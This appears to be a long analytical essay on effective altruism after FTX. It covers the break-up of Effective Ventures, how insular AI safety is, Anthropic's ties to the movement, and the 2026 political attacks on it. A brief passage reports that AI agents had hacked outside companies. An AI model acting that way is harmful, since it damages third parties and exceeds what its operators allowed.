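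Koehler (2025) argued in *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well* that AI work needs effective altruism. She wanted people who could keep changing their plans, because researchers had only recently begun to worry about people using AI to seize power. She also wanted people who reason openly about right and wrong, because the industry offers so much money and power to those who don't. The separate AI safety community seemed to her more professional but less inclined to revisit its goals or ask whether AI systems should have rights, though she cautioned that she didn't know that community deeply. She thought a new moral movement devoted to AI might be better still, but that it would take too long to build and would probably fail.

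Caleb Parikh supported her with a list of prominent AI safety researchers who had posted on the forum and, in his view, shared its values, though he admitted that he knew a lot of effective altruists. Another user, David T, pointed out that the result depends on which work counts as most valuable. If effective altruists choose the important areas and then steer people into them, they will find effective altruists there. The list shows how much the movement contributed to the field, but not that the next good researchers will need the same background.

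Holly Elmore, who founded the US branch of the campaign group PauseAI, thought the movement had already lost the flexibility Koehler was defending. She called its AI safety work "a talent program for Anthropic", and said young members were afraid to disagree with the view that they should take elite jobs at AI companies. West replied that, in his experience, effective altruists made up less than a quarter of the trust and safety teams at leading companies, but more than 80% of the people on the least glamorous AI safety projects he had worked on. Elmore didn't dispute that useful work existed elsewhere, but she thought the companies still attracted most of the people the movement trained.

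In October 2025 MacAskill proposed that effective altruism keep working on global health, animal welfare and effective giving while also helping society through the whole transition to advanced AI. He called this a "third way", because some people thought the movement had done its job by discovering AI safety and could now fade away, while others wanted it to return to its earlier causes. The new work would include problems that AI safety groups often leave alone, such as AI-assisted coups, the welfare of AI systems and the governance of space. He suggested giving these areas 30% or more of introductory courses and, initially, about 15% of the movement's people.

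AI safety and preventing AI-assisted coups illustrate Koehler's argument about small causes. AI safety researchers could already apply for fellowships, and some companies offered starting pay of around $1 million a year, including shares. Someone who wanted to prevent an AI-assisted coup had almost no established route into the work. MacAskill didn't want to close AI safety student groups, which were growing quickly. His best guess was that campuses should have both these groups and ones that cover several causes, with shared events.

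He also complained that a "PR mentality" had persisted after the FTX crisis, with the movement's organisations asking what was good for the brand instead of which ideas were true and important. He didn't claim to know what they should have done straight after the collapse, but he thought the habit had driven discussion out of public view and convinced more people that the movement was finished. In his view, extra caution gained effective altruism little because it would be controversial whatever it did.

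A former CEA employee makes a related criticism in *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA*, saying that CEA treated FTX as a branding problem when it was a problem of trust. MacAskill went further and said the focus on the brand failed even to help the brand. CEA's growth in 2025 makes that look too harsh, although bigger conferences don't show that outsiders think better of the brand.

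MacAskill's plan has its own risk of groupthink. One person who worked on some of the areas he listed said they wouldn't press a button to double the number of people in them if all the newcomers leaned towards consequentialism, the view that only outcomes make actions right or wrong. Each newcomer might be reasonable, but together they could decide what counts as a problem in a young field. A general movement that supplies a new field with people can therefore also give them all the same blind spots.

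### Does a separate field open up or close in?

AI safety already looks closed to many outsiders. Transformer describes researchers who share donors, offices, friends and partners, mostly in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, and who often publish on LessWrong instead of in journals. To join the more selective AI Alignment Forum, researchers must earn the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough. This closeness saves time. Alex Altair, who was hiring for a small research team, found it much easier to take on someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. But the closeness also lets a few people's enthusiasms determine what many others study.

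Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) blames the same insularity for the field's weak public support. The field had long preferred private meetings with officials and executives to public campaigning. Between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, most of them white men, protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026. The article also cites a survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts, who named insularity as one of the field's main mistakes. The survey is apparently *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), whose interviewer also found more disagreement with the field's standard views than expected. So people in the field may be isolated without all thinking alike.

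Transformer didn't go easy on the AI safety field, even though its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), is also one of the field's largest funders.

Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured one part of this isolation in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They studied 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, comparing AI safety with AI ethics, which deals more with present harms such as bias. About 83% of the links between co-authors were within the same field. Just 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two fields, and removing the 200 best-connected authors raised the share of links within the same field to about 90%.

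The divide may be less complete than it sounds. Roytburg and Miller sorted authors by the keywords in their papers, and 51% of those with at least two papers had used terms from both fields. But they left out LessWrong and other unrefereed work, where AI safety may be more isolated. They also didn't compare researchers inside and outside effective altruism, so we can't tell from their figures whether leaving the movement makes anyone more or less insular.

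Transformer's articles can't show that either, because the field they describe had never fully separated. Effective altruism makes up a small part of global health but dominates AI safety, whose researchers still share its donors and speak at its conferences. If an organisation drops the effective altruism name but keeps the same funders and friends, it loses the malaria specialist who might have questioned its priorities and gains few new critics. It may become much more open to criticism if it recruits engineers, academics and campaigners who never belonged to the movement, though perhaps not about whether they should be working on AI.

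Some of that recruitment has started. Akshyae Singh, who grew up in India and felt that the field ignored people like him, co-founded a programme that trains YouTube, TikTok and Instagram creators to talk about AI safety. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, worries that a popular movement might take up data centres, child safety and everything else people dislike about AI, and then drop existential risk when politicians start to bargain. Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, replies that Congress will pass AI laws anyway, and that the organised groups that turn up will decide what is in them.

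## How did the shared organisations break up or change course?

Effective Ventures became more centralised before it broke up. After FTX failed, its British and American charities began to coordinate all their projects' legal, financial and communications strategies much more than before, according to Effective Ventures' *Announcing interim CEOs of EVF*. This lasted about a year. Effective Ventures announced its settlement with the FTX estate on 13 December 2023, and said in the same post that CEA, 80,000 Hours, Giving What We Can and its other projects would become independent organisations, probably within one to two years.

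### Why Effective Ventures let its projects go

Effective Ventures at first gave only brief reasons for the break-up. It said it had made starting projects easier, but many were now well established, and the events of the previous year had made the drawbacks of a shared structure more obvious. Rob Gledhill, who later ran the British charity, told forum users that the Charity Commission hadn't encouraged the break-up and that Effective Ventures wasn't trying to pre-empt regulatory action.

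Zachary Robinson gave a fuller explanation in October 2024, in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures*. Most of the projects had said they wanted to leave. A lawsuit over one project cost all of them, and a charity that holds a lot of money is an attractive target for lawsuits. The projects also wanted different policies. Some wanted to speak often and openly as part of effective altruism, while others did little public outreach and didn't use the name, so any single policy on risk was a compromise that annoyed both groups.

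The number of projects sharing a charity made a large difference to the risk of a crisis. Suppose each of 12 projects has a 2% chance of attracting a serious legal claim in a given year, and their shared funder has a 3% chance of failing. If the projects share one charity, they have about a 24% chance of a crisis that year. A project with its own legal entity has about a 5% chance, and more than half of that comes from the risk of the funder failing, which legal separation does not reduce.

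One forum user asked why the same reasoning wouldn't apply to Alphabet, which owns Google and several other companies. Another replied that companies like Alphabet usually own subsidiaries that are separate corporations, so one subsidiary isn't normally liable for claims against another. Effective Ventures could have copied this structure, but its projects would then have had to be so independent that there would have been little reason to keep them together.

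A more practical proposal in the same discussion was to keep fiscal sponsorship but move it to a dull organisation that did nothing else. Its board would be made up of people with the time and skill to supervise projects, rather than some of the most prominent people in the movement. Robinson also thought there was room for a new host, since running their own operations is a heavier burden for small projects, but he didn't think it should be Effective Ventures, given its history and its two parallel boards.

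### What each project had to build

| Project | When it announced its plan | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy and the Centre for the Governance of AI | – | Out by October 2024 |
| Giving What We Can | December 2023 | Left on 31 August 2024 |
| 80,000 Hours | December 2023 | Left on 1 April 2025 |
| EA Funds | April 2025 | Merged into CEA on 1 July 2025, inside Effective Ventures |
| CEA | January 2024 | Still inside Effective Ventures in April 2026 |

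Giving What We Can said it wanted to leave Effective Ventures to "better manage our own legal and reputational risks". It registered a new American charity, began registering others in Britain and Canada, and recruited boards for them. It also had to move its brand, contracts, website, member data and donation platform out of Effective Ventures. The donation platform was the delicate part, because Giving What We Can uses it to raise money for other charities and had to sign each of them up again in each country before switching over.

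80,000 Hours chose a simpler arrangement, with two British organisations and none in the United States. A nonprofit company runs the website, podcast, job board and careers advice, and a registered charity takes donations and owns the intellectual property. Bowerman (2023) announced the decision to leave in *80,000 Hours spin out announcement and fundraising*, and asked for $1.2 million to cover general activities until mid-2024.

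The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) was the largest project and has taken the longest to leave Effective Ventures. In *CEA is spinning out of Effective Ventures* (January 2024), CEA estimated that leaving would take 12 to 24 months, because it needed new legal entities and its own finance, legal and support staff, and had visas to sort out. Two years later, it was the last project left and was aiming to leave in early to mid-2026. Its website still called it an Effective Ventures project in April 2026, and it isn't clear whether it has left since.

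By then a forum user had asked why CEA didn't just keep Effective Ventures if everyone else had left. CEA replied that it wanted a structure designed for one organisation. Effective Ventures needs a chief executive in each country, while the new CEA will need only one.

Independence made CEA's operations team much bigger. It grew from 5 people to 16 during 2025, or from about an eighth of CEA's staff to about a quarter. Some of this growth came from the Effective Ventures operations team, nine of whose members transferred to CEA that year. According to EV Ops, that team had started inside CEA and separated at the end of 2021 so that it could serve more projects.

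EA Funds, by contrast, joined CEA. In the Centre for Effective Altruism's *EA Funds and CEA are merging*, the two organisations said that running a grantmaking charity in several countries was "devilishly difficult" and that EA Funds was more likely to survive inside CEA than alone. They acknowledged that fund managers employed by CEA might be biased against projects that compete with it. They also promised that money given to one fund would stay in that fund.

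The merger keeps some of the old problem because CEA houses separate funds for global health, farm animal welfare and long-term risks, and also runs the movement's conferences and forum. The promise stops CEA from spending the animal fund's donations on a conference, but a lawsuit over a conference would still be against the organisation that holds those donations. Donors to the Animal Welfare Fund have therefore gained much less legal protection from the break-up than members of Giving What We Can have.

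### The lessons Effective Ventures published

Robinson's reflections describe the rules that projects leaving Effective Ventures could copy. Effective Ventures now keeps a list of people whose money it won't accept, and at least one project decided not to approach a donor because of the new checks. But the screening service it uses relies mostly on legal cases and reports of past misconduct, so it may miss a fraudster nobody has caught. It would probably have found little on Bankman-Fried in early 2022.

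The changes to conflict-of-interest rules seem more likely to help. Board members now have to declare investments, gifts and close relationships when they join, and they are asked about new conflicts at every vote. Staff must also report personal relationships that affect hiring, grants or management. Robinson says members often step aside even when the rules don't require it, and he worries slightly that the boards have started to lose useful votes as a result.

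Both boards have changed completely since FTX failed. Effective Ventures used to look for familiarity with effective altruism and backgrounds in fields such as philosophy in board members, and now puts more weight on experience running organisations. It checks candidates' references and social media, asks what controversies they might bring, and lets its project heads object.

Robinson had a conflict of interest because he ran both CEA and the American half of Effective Ventures. His colleagues searched for a long time but couldn't find anyone suitable to take over the Effective Ventures job, which was stressful, very public, and due to end when the organisation closed.

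Robinson's broadest complaint is that the movement's organisations undervalue experience compared with intelligence and shared values, especially in law and finance. A commenter who had agreed with him, and had wanted Effective Ventures to hire more outside experts, made a spreadsheet of its major problems to prove the point. The commenter was dismayed to find that experts from outside the movement had done worse about as often as they had done better. Another user replied that the test was unfair if the experts had arrived only after insiders had created the problem. Robinson's examples support that reply. The charities paid much more for legal work because they bought it in a hurry during a crisis, and he thinks many of the reforms could have come before FTX failed.

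### The manor

Protos' *FTX-funded charity Effective Ventures to shut down in the UK* reports that Gledhill announced in 2024 that Effective Ventures would also sell Wytham Abbey, a 15th-century manor house near Oxford. The charity had bought the house with a £17 million grant as a place for people to meet and work on what it called globally significant problems.

The asking price for the house started at £15 million and fell to £12 million a year later. The house sold on 11 November 2025 for £5.95 million, just over a third of the original grant. Protos' *FTX-linked Effective Ventures sells UK manor at $14.5M loss* puts the loss at £10.7 million. The charity had already written £8.6 million off the building's value in its accounts to June 2025. Gledhill blamed the market for country estates and said the proceeds would go to high-impact charities, including Effective Ventures' own operations.

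The manor had caused an argument about whether a movement devoted to careful spending should own one. Selling it ended the argument but didn't recover the money spent on it. Every other project in the same charity, including Giving What We Can, had shared the embarrassment.

The rest of the wind-down has also been slow. In 2024 the British charity expected to close in "2025 or beyond", but its next accounts gave the date as "2026 or beyond". Its income fell from £31.6 million to £12 million in a year, roughly as one would expect when projects left and took their donors with them. In May 2026, Open Charities still listed it as a registered charity whose projects included 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, though both had left.

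### A new mission at one organisation, an old one at the other

In the spring of 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would concentrate on careers that could help make AI go well. A few weeks later it left Effective Ventures, the charity it had been part of. It said it didn't expect independence to change its programmes, so the break-up doesn't seem to have caused the turn to AI.

In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) counted it as a success that members of the effective altruism movement still named it as a major reason they had got involved. It did not present its change of course as an escape from a damaged brand either. Its name had never included "effective altruism", so it could narrow its mission without renaming anything.

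People spent 30% more hours with 80,000 Hours' material in 2024 than in 2022, and by the time of the review, the total for 2025 was already more than double that for all of 2024, mostly because of videos. A forum user calculated that its spending per hour of attention had risen from about $15 in 2022 to $18 in 2024. These figures don't show how much of the audience growth came from the new focus on AI, since 80,000 Hours was also getting much better at making videos.

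After it turned to AI, there was less help for people who hadn't decided between malaria and AI, which is the main loss that critics of separation had feared. Asked about this on the forum, Robinson said he wanted careers advice covering every cause to be available, but that CEA didn't have the staff to provide it. He hoped that Probably Good, a smaller careers organisation that was restarting its advice service, would take on much of the work.

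The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) could have changed its mission too, since its board and search committee were open to other directions when they looked for a new chief executive after FTX. Robinson, who got the job, decided that CEA would keep introducing people to the general ideas of effective altruism and leave the choice of cause to them. He also ruled out closing, splitting up or renaming the organisation, according to a CEA strategy post.

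He announced this in August 2024 in *CEA will continue to take a principles-first approach to EA*. One commenter wanted CEA to add transparency to its principles. The commenter pointed out that the movement had started by reviewing other charities, and said it looked hypocritical to demand openness from them without practising it. The criticism was fair, because CEA's parent charity had published only one sentence of findings from a long investigation into FTX.

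CEA has tried to repair effective altruism's reputation. It wants people outside the movement to understand effective altruism better, partly so that members can do useful work elsewhere without the name hindering them. In 2025 it relaunched the movement's website and ran a campaign of personal stories. It also tried to build a group of public spokespeople, but cut back on this because coordinating them took too much time. It hired five people for its communications team and lost three.

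CEA also described a collective action problem, in which people benefit from the brand but don't help to maintain it. It thought this was easing, because more members were willing to speak up for effective altruism in public. CEA said that public opinion seemed to have stabilised, but didn't claim much of the credit. It was also preparing for *The Altruists*, a Netflix series about FTX.

Robinson was still defending the general approach in November 2026. He told AFP, in the interview eNCA republished, that AI safety currently gets the most emphasis of any cause, but "it would be false to say EA is AI safety". A newcomer might find that hard to believe, since the movement's best-known careers service now concentrates on AI.

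### AI safety programmes under their own names

Several organisations now recruit for AI safety without asking anyone to join effective altruism first. BlueDot Impact, for example, teaches AI safety courses, mostly online, to people who may never have heard of the movement. It was a project of Effective Ventures when FTX failed and has since become independent.

Kairos, which grew directly out of CEA, provides most of the support for university AI safety groups. CEA used to have its own staff for that. The student groups Kairos helps can advertise a course on AI without including global health. The mentoring programme MATS serves people later in the same career path, who already want to do research.

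Kairos, BlueDot and MATS have their own names, staff and programmes, but Open Philanthropy has funded all three. A student could join a university group that Kairos supports, take a BlueDot course and get a place at MATS without ever going to an effective altruism event, yet every step would have depended partly on the same foundation. If the foundation lost interest in AI safety or got into trouble of its own, all three organisations could lose funding at the same time.

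### Who still shares what?

The break-up has mostly dealt with the legal ties. 80,000 Hours is no longer responsible for what happens at Giving What We Can, and a regulator investigating one of them has no automatic reason to question the other's trustees.

The organisations still have many of the same people. When 80,000 Hours became independent, four of the seven people on its two new boards worked at Open Philanthropy, CEA, Effective Ventures or Longview. But the other three came from the British government's AI Security Institute, a forecasting institute and METR, which tests what AI models can do.

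Anna Weldon is the clearest example of the overlap. She was director of internal operations at Open Philanthropy when she joined the American board of Effective Ventures in February 2024, according to an announcement republished by The Nonlinear Library. She then became CEA's chief operating officer, and she sat on both boards of 80,000 Hours. Robinson had also worked at Open Philanthropy before he ran Effective Ventures and CEA. There's no sign that either did anything wrong, and an experienced person who knows all of these organisations is useful on a board. But a dispute between CEA and 80,000 Hours, or a scandal at their main funder, would put the same few people in the position that MacAskill and Beckstead were in when FTX failed. The new rules on declaring conflicts make this less dangerous than it was in 2022.

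Funding is at least as concentrated as before the collapse, which left Open Philanthropy as the only very large donor. In October 2023, two months before the break-up was announced, Open Philanthropy's *80,000 Hours general support* (2023) recorded two grants worth $4.25 million, about 40% of what 80,000 Hours spent in 2024. Open Philanthropy also paid the running costs of EA Funds and continued to support CEA. CEA lists dependence on a single funder among the risks it wants to reduce, and the Animal Welfare Fund has made the most progress on this so far.

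Giving What We Can has kept its ties to the movement by choice. CEA counted 151 new 10% pledges at its conferences in 2025, 41 of them at a single event in New York. A collapse in attendance at those conferences would therefore hurt Giving What We Can, even though it and CEA are no longer part of the same charity.

The effective altruism name has been the hardest thing to separate, because no organisation owns it. In September 2026, Manifund, a small charity that funds projects close to effective altruism, hired Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda, pleaded guilty to fraud and gone to prison. Toon (2026) reported in *FTX and Alameda Research still causing the effective altruists problems* that Manifund's chief executive, Austin Chen, had presented the hire as good news but admitted that it "could blow up quite badly", and soon wondered whether it would close the charity.

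Robinson responded that CEA wouldn't hire anyone with a recent conviction for financial fraud into a finance role, whatever the effect on its reputation. He believed in second chances, but thought Ellison hadn't yet earned this one. He also said that nobody runs effective altruism and that Manifund could hire anyone it liked. CEA could, however, refuse to give Manifund a platform, such as a recruiting booth at its events. Robinson could speak much more freely than the movement's leaders could in late 2022, when Effective Ventures required central approval for public statements about FTX.

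Others still blamed the whole movement. Two months later, Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) ran a photograph of Ellison leaving court and called Manifund an "EA fundraising body", though the caption mentioned that the hire had caused an uproar.

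## Has distance from the name protected AI safety?

After FTX failed, many members of the effective altruism (EA) movement stopped using the name "EA" but kept promoting its ideas, and some began to call themselves "EA-adjacent". For those who worked on AI, dropping the name looked like an easy way to protect themselves from the movement's next scandal. In 2026 the Trump administration attacked effective altruism by name, and its main target was an AI company whose leaders had already said they weren't part of the movement.

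### What Anthropic's leaders left out

In March 2025 *Wired* asked Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, about effective altruism. She said she wasn't the expert on it, didn't "identify with that terminology" and thought it "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, a philosopher who helps shape the character of Anthropic's Claude AI models, said she had met effective altruists at the company, "but it's not a theme of the organization or anything".

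Two days later an anonymous forum user, burner2 (2025), in *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA*, listed what these answers had left out:

- Daniela Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, later helped run Open Philanthropy, and joined Anthropic in January 2025.
- Her brother Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge. He had shared a house with Karnofsky while advising Open Philanthropy.
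- Askell was the 67th person to sign the pledge, and William MacAskill is her former husband.
- Zachary Robinson of CEA sat on a trust with formal power over the company, along with a former managing director of GiveWell and the head of a charity GiveWell had long funded.
- Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried were all early investors.

A commenter then found Daniela Amodei and Karnofsky's 2017 wedding page, where the couple wrote "We are both excited about effective altruism" and asked guests to give to charities that GiveWell recommends.

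None of this proves that Amodei or Askell still considered herself an effective altruist in 2025. Scribner reports that neither Amodei sibling has ever identified as one, and people's interests change in eight years. But a reader who knew nothing else about Anthropic would have wrongly thought the connection was slight. An Anthropic employee who does identify with the movement made much the same point in the comments on *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, saying that the quotations were misleading on their own. The employee described Anthropic as far closer to effective altruism than almost any other large company, though much less close than the movement's own organisations. The employee also had some sympathy for anyone whose public statements a journalist was searching for the most damning line.

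Some users thought it was unfair to quote a wedding page. One had tried to fill leadership jobs in the movement, and several candidates had declined because they didn't want the forum discussing their personal lives. Others replied that the leaders of a company building such powerful technology should expect questions about who influences them, a view Anthropic's political opponents shared.

### Fear, disappointment and disagreement

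A later EA Forum essay used the same two quotations in arguing that the shock of the FTX collapse had made many people evasive about effective altruism. On this account, people who had organised their lives around a fast-growing movement saw it lose more than half its money within days and assumed that outsiders blamed them. They then hired cautious communications advisers or privately redefined "effective altruist" to mean someone more extreme than themselves.

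The writer thought this made them look worse, because anyone who asks about a person's connection to the movement probably already knows something about it. Amodei could have said she had been involved for several years, still liked the core ideas and saw Anthropic's work as separate.

A simple calculation supports this advice. Suppose a company loses a little goodwill with each listener when it answers honestly, and five times as much when it is caught being evasive. Evasion is then the better choice only if fewer than one listener in five finds out. Most customers will never check, but a journalist or political opponent probably will, and will tell the others.

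The essay was less convincing when it argued that outsiders barely knew effective altruism existed and hardly remembered FTX. This matched the national surveys at the time, but it was already doubtful in the technology industry. One commenter on burner2's post said that many people there disliked the movement, partly because they believed, wrongly in the commenter's view, that it was behind the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in 2023. The essay's writer guessed that perhaps 20% of people in technology recognised the name, and that few of them gave it much thought.

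People also drop a label for reasons other than fear of association. One commenter, who had been involved since 2012, stopped using the name before FTX failed. They had complained to prominent members about a popular blogger's politics and received what seemed a feeble answer. Other users disputed the complaint, but people who feel let down may leave whether or not they are right. The commenter suspected that FTX had similarly alienated members who thought their leaders had either ignored warning signs or been too incompetent to see them.

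Other people had changed their priorities. *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes a "tidal wave" of former effective altruists who now identify only as people working on AI safety and feel that the movement's ideas have served their purpose. Anthropic's staff may also have a real disagreement with the movement, because Anthropic is already trying to build artificial general intelligence, while many effective altruists want to debate whether anybody should.

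Some people avoid the label because they don't want to spend a conversation explaining which part of the movement they mean. The commenter who had left before the FTX collapse compared this to being a liberal Episcopalian and telling someone who has only met Mormons that you are a Christian. In Britain, many people who worked on the movement's causes avoided the label even before 2020.

It's hard to know which of these reasons applies to a particular person, and that person may not know either. One forum user admitted distancing themselves from effective altruism for a mix of job prospects, persuasiveness and status, and suspected that the flattering explanation wasn't always the true one. A PauseAI campaigner handled this better. She no longer identified much with effective altruism because her campaign included people who rejected many of its ideas, but she explained her connection to it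 and defended its principles whenever anyone asked.

### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

The first big attack of 2026 grew out of a contract dispute. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for every lawful purpose, but Anthropic wouldn't allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism to force the military into submission. Jacob_Peacock (2026) copied his statement to the forum in *Pete Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply-chain risk*. Hegseth also mocked Anthropic's "defective altruism".

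This attack came with penalties. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, President Trump announced a government-wide ban on Anthropic's tools, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and bar military contractors from doing business with it. Anthropic replied that the US had historically reserved this designation for adversaries and promised to challenge it in court.

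The second round, about AI policy in general, began in September, after AI agents had hacked outside companies and several industry leaders had called for slower development. Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax. The Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, its under secretary for research, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former White House AI czar, said organisations linked to effective altruism formed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wanted tougher regulation. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, described an organised effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

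A memo then circulated inside the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* that its author was a Trump political adviser who didn't work there. The memo named Dario Amodei as one of the people who "built the [EA] network". It also mentioned his sister and her husband's former job at a philanthropy, and called these ties "The Anthropic knot". Anthropic's leaders had denied belonging to the movement, but the memo based its case on family, marriage and employment.

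Other critics also traced people's connections. In February, a few days before Hegseth's statement, Spiked's *The cult that wants to give human rights to robots* (2026) started from a newspaper profile of Askell and attacked the whole movement. Rao (2026), in *EA Safety*, was friendlier, since he has had friends for nearly 20 years in the rationalist community, which overlaps heavily with AI safety. He still called the entire scene the "EA formation", whatever its members call themselves.

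### Bankman-Fried's shares

Anthropic's critics could tell an even simpler story about Bankman-Fried. He invested $500 million through Alameda in October 2021, when Anthropic had about 40 employees and hadn't yet released Claude, according to Huxiu's *史上最遗憾一笔投资* (2026). He indirectly held about 13.56% of the company. Tallinn had led Anthropic's first round, which raised $124 million, and Moskovitz had also invested in it. Bankman-Fried's round raised $580 million, so his money made up about 70% of Anthropic's first $704 million.

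Strom (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI*, was therefore right that much of the early money came through Bankman-Fried. Strom went much further, arguing that Amodei's calls for AI rules resembled Bankman-Fried's calls for cryptocurrency rules because largely the same people were behind both. He called the groups that supported AI regulation "a clan" whose independence was "entirely made up".

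An investor's fraud is not evidence about whether AI is dangerous. Bankman-Fried also had no financial interest left in Anthropic by the time Strom wrote. The FTX estate had sold the shares two years earlier to repay FTX's creditors, and recovered about $1.34 billion. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*, reports that the buyers stood to make a fortune when Anthropic went public. The former financial tie was still useful to critics.

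Separate names don't make AI safety groups independent if they share donors and friends. Several of these groups have also worked with or been funded by people who own part of an AI company. They would have a stronger reply to Strom's complaint about independence if they published who funded them and could point to cases where they had criticised Anthropic.

### Would Anthropic have been a target anyway?

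Anthropic already had ties to effective altruism in June 2024, when, by its own account, it began supporting the US military. Those ties didn't suddenly increase in 2026, but Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and its chief executive kept warning about AI. Opponents who now had other reasons to attack the company seem to have used the ties against it.

Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was among those who called for slower AI development in September 2026. But Amodei remained the main target. Curi and Caputo found that people around Trump regarded him as the chief spokesman for AI safety and disliked how many Democrats and former Biden officials worked for his company. A senior official said that staff had advised against a meeting with the president because "Dario's a little too weird". Leaving effective altruism entirely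 would not have solved most of these problems.

Cooperation hadn't protected Anthropic either. A commenter on the forum thread *Department of War* pointed out that the company had supplied the military through a partner with close ties to the administration's side of politics. Another member worried that effective altruism had a serious image problem with half the American political spectrum, and thought the other comments were making it worse. Several members had the opposite reaction to Hegseth's statement, and one had "never been more proud" of the movement. Government hostility may therefore lead some people to use the name again.

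These cases could make distance look less useful than it is, because reporters write about the people who get attacked, and nobody has counted how many meetings groups have got by avoiding the name. Suppose 50 AI safety groups avoid it, and 45 get meetings they would otherwise have lost, while the other five appear in a memo about effective altruism. Anyone who reads only the memo will conclude that avoiding the name failed, although it worked for most of the groups.

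Distance from the name probably still helps with students and busy officials who will never look up a group's donors. It protects much less against someone paid to find a connection. A group that expects to fight over legislation will face such opponents, and should assume that its funders, board members and old forum posts will all become public.

### Did the attacks work?

The administration doesn't seem to have stopped people worrying about AI, if that was its aim. Forlini thought anti-AI feeling had grown since the campaign began. In the *Politico* poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, but we can't confirm from this that the feeling had grown. People also had other reasons to worry, as AI agents had just broken into companies' systems and the heads of several AI laboratories were asking for a slowdown.

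The November midterms also went badly for the administration, with Democrats winning both houses of Congress. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Transformer judged that AI hadn't decided many votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The AI industry's campaign groups did poorly, and groups that favoured safety rules did well. Transformer thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although Trump would still have to sign it.

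That is good news for AI safety, but it is weak evidence about the label's effect. Voters had many reasons to choose Democrats, and few were voting on effective altruism. The attacks might have reduced support for AI rules by a few points while the hacking incidents raised it by more. A pollster could isolate the label's effect by describing the same AI bill to two random groups and telling only one that effective altruists support it.

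The philosopher Peter Singer, whose ideas helped inspire effective altruism, thought the administration had chosen its enemy badly. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (2026), he pointed out that Trump was very unpopular, while *The Economist* had reported that most people familiar with effective altruism's ideas supported it. Earlier surveys had found the same. But those surveys covered people who had heard of the movement before the president's allies began to define it, and a Republican who first heard of it in September 2026 may feel differently.

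The larger danger for AI safety may be that it becomes a partisan issue. Forlini found that some people worried the attacks would disrupt the agreement forming on AI rules, and cited a survey in which about 70% of effective altruists leaned left. AI risk had divided the two parties much less than climate change did. If Republican politicians come to see safety testing as an effective altruist project, a bill could lose votes it needs even though most of the public supports it.

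### Shrimp and bed nets

After FTX, malaria charities worried about the behaviour of a donor who mostly supported long-term causes, and in 2026 they had to worry about an argument over AI. The memo accused the movement of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families", a charge that covers both global health and animal welfare. Its author wanted to discredit AI safety and used the other causes to do it. Moskovitz had made a similar complaint about digital minds, and the memo did accuse effective altruists of caring more about possible machine minds than about Americans.

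The reputational harm therefore went in both directions. Concern for shrimp made AI safety look eccentric, and the fight over AI exposed a much larger audience to a hostile description of people who buy bed nets. This could hurt a malaria charity even if it agreed with the administration about AI.

Olvera (2026), a member of the movement, complained in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* that it had funded bed nets and cheaper housing but was now famous for saying that AI will kill everyone, a view many members don't hold. She thought much of the movement was staying silent while the administration and the press singled it out. Singer similarly responded to the attacks by pointing out that GiveWell had directed $1.4 billion to charities that should save more than 340,000 lives, at about $4,100 per life.

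Robinson said in his AFP interview that effective altruism isn't just AI safety and that global health gets more money. This is a good answer to the claim that the movement only cares about AI. But people learn about a movement from what its members talk about, and few people will look up where its money goes.

Some of the suspicion is older than the Trump administration's campaign. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* had already accused the movement of using global poverty to attract people and then leading them to fears about AI. Open Philanthropy's working group had admitted something similar about some outreach in 2023. Recruiting openly for AI safety also keeps malaria charities from looking like a way to draw people into AI work.

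There is no evidence yet that the attacks have cost global health or animal charities any donations. GiveWell hasn't published its figures for 2026, and they will be as hard to interpret as its totals after FTX, because donors will also be reacting to the stock market and to cuts in foreign aid.

### Too close to the companies

The administration accused effective altruists of trying to hold back the AI industry, but other critics saw them as part of it. Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, published online in AI Frontiers, that the movement had grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. He wanted humanists to take the lead instead. Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argued in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced the movement because it justified their wealth.

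These critics and Trump's allies could both be partly right. Effective altruists helped build Anthropic, and others are among its strongest opponents. An organisation that moves further from the AI companies to satisfy these critics won't necessarily satisfy Trump's allies, since Sacks objects to the regulation the organisation wants.

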